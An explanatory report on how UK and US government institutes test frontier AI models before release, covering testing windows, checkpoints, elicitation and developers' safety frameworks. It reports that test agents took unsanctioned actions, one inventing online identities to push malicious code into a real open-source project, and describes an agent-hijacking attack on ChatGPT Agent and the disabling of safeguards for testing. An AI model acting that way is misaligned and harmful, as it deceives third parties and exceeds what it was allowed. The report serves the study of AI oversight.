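# Testing windows, checkpoints and depth of access in government testing of AI models

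## What government testers do and what they are asked to confirm

In government testing of frontier AI models, a state institute examines the most capable AI systems, usually before the public can use them and with the consent of the company that built them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this work. Their staff look mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for ways around the protections developers put on their models.

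Large developers have published rules for how they will handle dangerous models, and the institutes' staff can test a model while the company can still change its plans for it. This raises the question of whether the tests can confirm that a company is following its own rules, although neither institute has the job of auditing those rules.

### What a developer promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, tests and decisions. A developer adheres to its framework by doing what it committed to. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards.

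The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. These can include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs and can block a request), monitoring of use, and account bans. In July 2025, OpenAI activated the safeguards for this threshold when it released ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer for the user. It did so as a precaution, and said in the product's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way.

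Somebody has to choose tests that stand in for a threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" and decide what result counts as crossing it. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, describes thresholds as capabilities that testers could test for and that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". The institute hoped eventually to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to define in advance which results would lie above it. Unless those results are defined in advance, two honest people can disagree about whether the same result shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

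### The two institutes and their agreements

UK AISI, which the British government created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, depends on developers' cooperation. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He also said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute recent core models before release. As of August 2026, Britain had not announced any compulsory testing.

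CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many were done before release, and the agreements also cover testing after release. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified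 settings.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the May agreements use the older name. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. When the center does not publish, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account or on leaks to learn what it found.

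The United States now has a second testing channel alongside the agreements. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it leaves nobody outside to catch errors. Participating developers give the government access to the models that meet the standard for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities in August. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White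 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI has some role in this scheme, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which also reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Private auditors will soon assess model safety as well. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company's board is to have a committee that reviews compliance with the accord. A company could comply with the accord but breach its own safety framework, or the reverse, because the two are separate documents.

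### The course of a test

An ordinary pre-release test has five steps. The institute and the developer agree on access, the developer supplies the model, the testers work out how to get its best performance, they run the tests, and they report to the developer. Much of a result's value depends on the first two steps.

The government testers and the developer agree on how many days the testers will have, which version of the model they will see, and whether its safeguards will be on or off. They also agree on whether the testers will see only the model's outputs or some of its internal workings too, and how much the developer will explain. Each of these terms can limit the result. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer makes the final decision on all of them.

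Developers can give government testers extensive access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave UK AISI for work on its safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025. UK AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. OpenAI also switched off particular protections on request so that the testers could probe one component at a time, and disabled the system that would otherwise have banned their accounts. This was a months-long collaboration covering several products, which OpenAI itself contrasts with one-off tests before a launch, so it is better evidence of what a willing developer can provide than of what testers normally get.

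The second step is receiving the model. Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the version testers receive may differ from the one customers will use. Its safeguards may differ too. NIST says developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if it complied.

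The testers then try to bring out the best performance a model is capable of on a task, which is called elicitation. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, or with a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. UK AISI lists other methods, including adjusting the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, training it further on examples from the relevant field, and breaking its safeguards. The testers develop these methods on one set of tasks and measure performance on another, because otherwise they could tune the model to the test and overstate what it can do.

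Testers worry more about the opposite error, underestimating what a model can do. In the same notes, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the most that a well-motivated actor might get from a model. A test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on capability than to a measurement of it, and the gap between the score and the true capability depends on the testers' skill and time.

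The institute described several kinds of test. Automated question sets are quick and cover a lot of ground. Agent tests give the model a job to do in a simulated environment, often finding a hidden piece of text in a computer system it has to break into. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of the model. Human uplift studies, the slowest kind, compare people working with the model against people working with existing tools such as a search engine. These studies come closest to testing a threshold about helping novices, but they are also the hardest to fit in before a release. UK AISI responded by working in tiers. It starts with the automated tests, and moves to manual work and then to full expert red-teaming only if something concerning or surprising turns up. The weakness of this approach, which the institute acknowledged as an open question, is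 that the automated tests may miss what should have triggered the next tier.

For a recent agent test, UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a fictional company with sensitive research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, and GPT-6 Astra also solved it. UK AISI, which published the result on 1 December 2026, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The Straits Times reported the details in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do, but poor evidence of what a customer could get them to do to a real, defended company.

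Such tests carry their own risks. In 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to eWEEK, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. It failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability, and these choices made the incidents possible.

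Finally, the testers report to the developer, who may fix what they found. This step can be the most useful one, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows. Its team had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. They found two flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. On further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

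### Models that never arrive

None of this happens unless the developer hands over the model. In September 2026 UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined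 to submit a model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story without confirmation from the White House or either company. De Zoete noted that his institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the gap was only partial. But the episode showed that a third party can block a test that a developer and an institute might both have wanted, so a list of tested models may have omissions worth asking about.

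### Four kinds of claim

When someone asks whether a developer has kept to its safety framework, they may have any of four claims in mind.

- The model has, or has not, reached a given capability threshold.
- The safeguards on a model that has reached a threshold are adequate to the risk.
- The developer followed the procedure it set itself, including the tests, reviews and approvals that had to come before release.
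- The developer applied the framework to every model that falls under it, including any that only its own staff use.

Tests provide the most direct evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards, because testers can observe both in its behaviour. They can learn much less from that behaviour about who approved the model's release or whether another model exists.

Even on capability and safeguards, UK AISI has been modest about what it can offer. It counts checking companies' claims among the main benefits of independent evaluation, but it also judged the science "too nascent" for a test to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Tests have become far more demanding in the roughly two years since that statement, but the difficulty remains because checking a claim and certifying a system require different amounts of evidence. If a developer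 claims that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, one well-documented case of such help is enough to refute the claim. If testers find no such case, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have needed more time.

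## Fitting the tests into the time before release

A testing window is the period in which outside testers can use a model before the developer releases it. In practice, it closes some days before the release, because the testers need time to check their results and the developer needs time to act on them. Some windows in 2025 lasted about a week, which is too short for most tests directly relevant to a capability threshold.

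### How long the tests take

The AI Security Institute has given rough durations for its three tiers of testing. It moves to the next tier only if the previous one gives it reason to.

- Tier 1 is automated. The tests take a few days, but quality checks and reporting stretch the whole process to one or two weeks. Testers can cover many subjects this way, at the price of low accuracy and little confidence that they have seen the best the model can do.
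- Tier 2 takes one to two weeks. Testers tune prompts and tools to the particular model by hand, devise new attacks, and read individual successes and failures closely. They may bring in some expert red-teaming. UK AISI uses this tier to reach meaningful conclusions about a model that looks more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous field.
- Tier 3 can take several weeks. It includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, and UK AISI keeps it for large jumps in capability or worrying results from the manual work.

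A tester planning a window has to add up the time each stage takes. If the automated tests take three working days, the manual work another five to ten, and the third tier three weeks, the total is 23 to 28 working days, not counting the time to write the final report. Testers can save time by overlapping the stages, for instance by booking biologists and security specialists before the manual work has finished, though sometimes those specialists will turn out not to be needed.

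These durations are only estimates. UK AISI called the tiers a pilot and an "ideal end state", and the tiers predate simulations on the scale of Zero Energy, the company network that took five months to build. Still, a tester with a week can probably complete the automated tier at most, perhaps without the full reporting. UK AISI warned that "strong claims should not be drawn directly from automated testing in isolation". So if a developer cites a week of government testing as evidence that its model is below a capability threshold, it is worth asking whether the testers got past the automated tier.

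### Preparing before the model arrives

Testers can gain time by doing some of the work before the testing window opens. UK AISI researches and designs its tests in advance so that staff can run them as soon as the model arrives. By the time they start connecting the model to their systems, they have written, reviewed, revised and approved the plans for the experiments and drafted the report.

The institute likens this to preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods before they collect data. Its plan opens with the background, including the risk model the test is meant to serve. It then describes the tasks, the baselines for comparison, the scoring, and how the testers will analyse and present the results. It also gives guidelines for elicitation, which cover how staff will look for the best prompts, tools and jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Finally,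 it sets out the form of the findings, including the headline statements the testers expect to make.

Testers can do much of the work, including collecting baselines, before they get the new model. UK AISI periodically runs its automated and agent tests on publicly available models, so it already has scores for comparison when a new one arrives. Testers can also measure, months ahead, how well human experts or novices do on the same tasks.

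Elicitation is harder to do in advance. UK AISI leaves the final prompts, tool set-up and settings out of the plan because its staff can only settle them by experimenting with the model. A short window therefore cuts into elicitation most, which makes the score more likely to understate what the model can do. The plan is also designed for the model the testers expected. If the actual model can do something they didn't anticipate, they have to design a new test during the window or leave that ability unexamined.

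Advance planning also helps anyone judging adherence. If the testers write down beforehand which result they would treat as meaningful help to a novice, they cannot change that threshold after seeing the score, and the developer cannot easily persuade them to. Outsiders still have to take some of this on trust. Medical researchers often file such plans in a public registry, whereas UK AISI describes an internal process with review by its research directors and external advisers. Readers can compare the final report with the plan only if the institute publishes both.

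### Windows in the rules and windows in practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, commits the companies that sign it to allow evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most of the risks and methods it covers. The commitment extends to independent external evaluators. Signatories must also supply enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is.

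*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code gives the number as an example of adequate time. A developer could therefore argue that ten days were enough for a familiar test. Even a five-day window is not automatically a breach, though a signatory that gave one should be able to explain why it was enough. A signatory can also skip external evaluation if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to find qualified evaluators.

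The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets a maximum instead. Developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so the longest window under the order is about as long as the Code's example. But a developer can also offer only three days, and it can offer none because the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

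The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. News summaries blurred this distinction. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, described the order as asking for previews before models reach the public. If a developer gives a model to selected companies in March and to everyone in May, the government's window under the order closes in March. Further testing in April would still precede the public release, but the selected companies would already be using the model.

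The order's window also covers only models that the government has designated for their cyber capabilities, so it gives no extra time to testers worried about biological weapons. Because developers can request this designation while a model is still under development, the process need not use up any of the 30 days.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, or about 64 working days, which would have been enough to run all three of UK AISI's tiers one after another. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of the draft in late May after an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*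 interprets the final 30 days as a compromise between officials focused on national security and officials opposed to regulation, which would mean the number was not based on how long the tests take.

According to Stanciuc, a White House official said that agencies finished the voluntary framework within the order's 60-day deadline. The framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it guarantees testers a minimum number of days.

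Testers in 2025 often had less time than any of these figures. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although elsewhere the paper gives "less than a week" for Sonnet 4.5. The two descriptions probably differ because the window was seven calendar days but five working days. UK AISI got access to an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares companies' practices. Anthropic released the model on 29 September. UK AISI used the time to look for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts at self-preservation, and to vary its test environments to see which features mattered.

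Other companies reported longer windows. The Future of Life Institute recorded the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before release: two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. Some of these figures come from the companies' own survey answers. Government testers may have had less time than these maximums, since UK AISI and CAISI were only two of the nine teams that tested GPT-5, and any of the nine may have had the longest window.

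xAI's answer conflicts with the finding of Charnock and colleagues that no developer appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. Their paper relied on public documents, so a private arrangement could have escaped them. But xAI did not name its evaluators, which leaves outsiders unable to check its answer.

| Window | Working days | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 20 or more | Example of adequate time, for companies that sign |
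| US executive order, May 2026 draft | Up to about 64 | Maximum in a draft the president did not sign |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 20–22 | Voluntary maximum, for designated models only |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (2025) | About 5 | Access for external evaluators |
| GPT-5 (2025) | More than 10, up to 15 | Longest for any one evaluator |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | More than 15, up to 25 | Longest for any one evaluator |
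| Grok 4 (2025) | More than 25 | Longest for any one evaluator, by xAI's account |

Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a 2026 model. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, but the length of the testing window does not seem to be public. Windows may now be longer or shorter than the 2025 figures.

### A worked schedule

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A tester has 30 agent tasks and wants the model to attempt each one 10 times, because a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next try. That makes 300 runs. Each run takes 20 hours, and the tester can keep 50 going at once, so the runs go through in six batches:

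$$\frac{30 \times 10}{50} \times 20 \text{ hours} = 120 \text{ hours}$$

If the tester then finds a bug that affected every run and has to repeat the whole test, the total is 240 hours, or ten days of continuous running.

Suppose the window opens at 9 a.m. on a Monday and closes at 5 p.m. on the last Friday, and the runs start immediately. A single pass ends at 9 a.m. on the first Saturday, and a repeat ends at 9 a.m. on the second Thursday.

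| Window | Full test once | Full test and one repeat | What else there is time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | Ends after the window closes | Does not fit | Automated question sets and a smaller agent test |
| 10 working days | 5 working days left | 2 working days left | The automated tier with its report, or a little manual work |
| 20 working days | 15 working days left | 12 working days left | The manual tier with its report, and perhaps a start on expert red-teaming |

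Real schedules are tighter than this because testers need time to set up before the main test. If the tester spends two days connecting the model and working out good prompts, the repeat no longer fits into ten working days and would end on the second Saturday. A weekend before the release can help slightly. In a window like the one for Sonnet 4.5, which ran from one Monday to the next, a single pass that started at once would finish with two days to spare.

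When time is short, re-running tests is one of the first things testers drop. Charnock and colleagues observe that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to re-run failed tests, design new methods, adapt old ones or build a scaffold for the particular model. This matters because bugs in agent tests tend to lower the score. If a broken tool prevents the model from opening a file, for example, the model fails a task it might have solved. Testers who have no time to re-run the affected tasks must discard them or report a score that is too low, which can lead to a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous capability.

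The tester can reduce this risk with a short trial run. Running each of the 30 tasks once, all at the same time, gives results in 20 hours and will reveal most bugs that affect a whole task. The trial and the full test together take 140 hours, compared with 240 for a full test followed by a full repeat.

If the test still does not fit into the time before release, the tester has to shrink it. Any of the following changes would halve the running time to 60 hours.

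- Run each task five times. The tester then knows the model's success rate less precisely.
- Use 15 tasks. This narrows the coverage, and UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge the rest.
- Stop each run after 10 hours. A model that would have succeeded in the fifteenth hour now counts as a failure.
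- Keep 100 runs going at once. This costs no evidence at all, but the developer has to allow it.

The last option is the best one, but it depends on the developer's usage limits, which are easy to overlook when negotiating access. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that external evaluators get higher limits than paying customers, but still face caps such as a maximum number of requests per minute or a daily limit on text. If a cap allows only 25 runs at once, the test in this example takes 240 hours instead of 120, so the tester loses five days of the official window. A tester should settle the usage limits at the same time as the dates.

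Adding staff shortens only some of the work. A larger team can read more transcripts and work on several subjects in parallel, but a 20-hour run still takes 20 hours, and the second tier has to wait for the results it depends on.

### Why developers keep windows short

Developers have good-faith reasons to want short testing windows. They earn no money from a finished model while testing delays its release, and business customers plan around release dates. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* identified the executive order's effect on release cycles and vendors' product plans as a key issue for corporate technology chiefs. Outside testing also takes staff time, because the developer has to set up access, answer questions and oversee the work.

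Outside testing also creates security risks. Testers may be using a version of the model that will help with an attack or a weapon, and a leak could expose trade secrets or methods that get past the safeguards. To address these risks, the executive order attaches confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections to the government's access.

Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities and have little confidence in the results. They also think developers could reduce most of these costs by borrowing from industries where outside assessment is routine. A single liaison can handle the testers' questions. A standard set of terms, such as the AEF-1 standard for external evaluations, saves negotiating new terms each time. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, and testers can work through an interface that keeps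 the model on the developer's servers.

This is a good answer on staff time and a fairly good one on security, since the chance of a leak probably depends more on how testers access the model than on whether they have two weeks or four. The scheduling problem remains, because a developer can give testers more days only by releasing later or starting the tests earlier, when the model may still differ a lot from the version customers will use.

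If a developer cannot spare the days, Charnock and colleagues suggest it could instead offer richer documentation or deeper access, such as log-probabilities. These show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, and they let a tester get a statistically useful result from fewer samples. But the paper acknowledges that testers usually need extra time to use deeper access, and that documentation is little use to a team without time to read it. Log-probabilities probably help most with short questions that have a known answer. They would do little for the 20-hour tasks in the example above, where the tester wants to know whether the model finishes.

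A short testing window breaches a developer's safety framework only if the framework commits the developer to a longer one. If the framework requires only some external testing before release, five days of testing comply just as twenty would, though five days produce much weaker evidence.

### When another government tests first

A tester's window can also shrink if another tester goes first. Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for US testers to see new models before UK AISI (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This could have shortened UK AISI's window. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

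Under such a policy, UK AISI can start testing only when the US testers finish, so each day of US testing leaves it one day less unless the developer postpones the release. If a model is ready 30 working days before release and US testing takes 20, UK AISI has 10, enough for its automated tier and a report. If the model is ready only 20 working days before release, UK AISI has none. The two governments could avoid this problem by testing at the same time, as their institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

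It is unclear how much testing time UK AISI lost. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly linked the request to these launches. If the companies did withhold those models, UK AISI had no time to test them before release, though its staff could still test the public versions afterwards. They could not do the same with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made available only to US organisations. Business Standard reported that British officials played down the likely impact. The pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month gives their view some support, because if a US-first policy was already in force, it still left time for a second tester.

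In October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The next day, Kanishka Narayan announced that Britain had kept its access to the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation. He did not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

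## Choosing which version of the model to test

A longer testing window only helps if testers have a version of the model to test, and a developer may not finish the release version until days before launch. Testers who want to start sooner have to test a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at one point in its training.

Suppose a developer will finish a model ten working days before release and can share a checkpoint twenty working days before that. Testers who wait for the finished model get ten days with it. If they start with the checkpoint, they get thirty days, enough for all three of UK AISI's tiers, but spend the first twenty on a version that is about to change. A developer can also share a series of checkpoints, as OpenAI (2024) described doing in the o1 system card, the safety document it published with the model on 5 December 2024. Outside red-teamers had various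 versions of o1 from October until early December.

### What can change before release

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text, which produces the base model. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems, use tools and decline harmful requests. Two checkpoints built from the same base model can perform very differently if one has had more post-training.

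Early checkpoints are often weak at using tools. An agent has to write its commands in a particular format, or the software around it cannot run them. A model that is still being trained may work out how to break into a system but fail because it formatted the command incorrectly. It then gets a low score because of a problem that may be fixed by release.

Testing an earlier checkpoint can give misleading results if the developer later changes what the model refuses. If the developer adds refusals late in training, the checkpoint will help with requests that the public version turns down. If the developer trains the model to stop refusing requests needlessly, the checkpoint will look less capable than the public version.

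Some changes to a model do not alter its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the text it places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave and which tools it has. The developer can also change how long the model reasons before answering.

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run for millions of users. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. This tends to reduce performance a little, so the public version may be slightly weaker than the one tested. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) noted that OpenAI openly publishes scores achieved under the best possible conditions, which may differ slightly from what most ChatGPT users get. It is better for a safety test to use the stronger version, because a finding of low capability then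 also holds for the weaker public one.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The best-documented early government test of an unfinished version was of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, and UK AISI tested it together. They ran separate tests of its cyber, biological, and software and AI development abilities, and gave OpenAI their initial findings before its release. UK AISI did not publish its biological results.

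In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described two ways in which their version fell short of the public one. It lacked some of the mitigations that OpenAI planned for the release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers dealt with the second problem by running the tests, fixing what they could, and running the tests again:

1. They ran preliminary tests on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that had held the model back.
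2. They adjusted the prompts and the test environments to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set to make them less frequent.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote the report.

The fixes included simple mechanisms that helped the agent recover from errors such as badly written commands, but they could not teach the model to write commands properly. METR, a research nonprofit that separately tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, had similar trouble. According to OpenAI, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, even after it had tailored its scaffold to the model. METR had no information about the tool formats that OpenAI had used in training. The estimate applies to METR's own tasks and scaffold, but it suggests that an early checkpoint's faults can account for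 most of what looks like inability.

US AISI's main cyber test was Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. The agent had ten attempts at each challenge. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, while the best of the older models it was compared with solved 35%. It solved every challenge that any of those models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. It solved one of the three on every attempt, but another only once in ten. Its lead was smaller in average success rate per attempt, at about 35% against 30%, with a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points on each figure.

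UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. At the easiest level, "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. At the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and Sonnet solved 46%. The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its opening summary but 36% in its detailed results. US AISI and UK AISI's public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses the lower figure. o1 did not beat the best older model on either figure.

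The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the comparison models, except on the cryptography challenges. They warned that a version with better tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". UK AISI added that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time it had.

Strictly speaking, the result did not cover the model that OpenAI released, so applying it to the release requires a further argument. The cryptography results probably still apply, because further post-training seldom removes an ability altogether. The case for applying the failures is weaker, since better tool use could have turned some of them into successes.

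The institutes also left some doubt about which version they had tested. They called it an "early version" in one part of the technical report and "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" in another. Giving the exact checkpoint name in both places would have avoided the confusion.

### The dispute over near-final checkpoints

OpenAI's own tests of o1 had the same problem. After the launch, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that by OpenAI's benchmarks o1 was worse in many ways than o1-preview, the version it replaced. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better.

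In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator thezvi collected this exchange and objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under the name of the one it released. Roon's defence was that these tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off its abilities. That purpose makes the problem worse, because tests on a weaker checkpoint can miss dangerous abilities that the released model has. To rule out such an ability, a tester needs a version at least as capable as the release.

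On 19 December, two weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2024) replied formally by adding a section to the system card. The section listed two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI had run its tests for disallowed content on the release version. The outside red-teaming had used the near-final version, as had the Preparedness Framework tests, which OpenAI used to decide whether it could release the model. OpenAI said that the two versions shared a base model, that the changes between them were incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and that it had determined the earlier results still applied.

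The addition showed that thezvi was right about the framework tests but wrong to think that none of OpenAI's own results were for the released model. He had also guessed that METR tested the final o1, when it had tested an earlier checkpoint. Better labels would have prevented both mistakes.

The earlier results still applied only if the late changes were unlikely to have altered them much. In OpenAI's cyber tests, the near-final checkpoint solved 13% of college-level challenges, while o1-preview had solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It then improved o1's instruction following before release, so the released model would probably have scored higher than the checkpoint.

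This is unlikely to have changed the decision on cyber risk. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview "Low", despite its higher scores, and the framework of the time allowed the release of models rated "Medium" or below. There was less room for error on chemical and biological risk, where OpenAI rated o1 "Medium" and a rating one level higher would have blocked the release. On that risk, the decision relied more on OpenAI's statement that the earlier results still applied, which outsiders had no way to check.

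Shorter schedules make this problem more likely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). If only a few days separate the finished model from its release, any test that takes weeks has to use an earlier checkpoint.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

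UK AISI has since published results for two checkpoints of the same model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 50 companies. UK AISI tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

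According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first checkpoint completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average. No model had completed it before. The checkpoint failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on an industrial control system.

UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that partners also got this version. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concluded that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

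| Version | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

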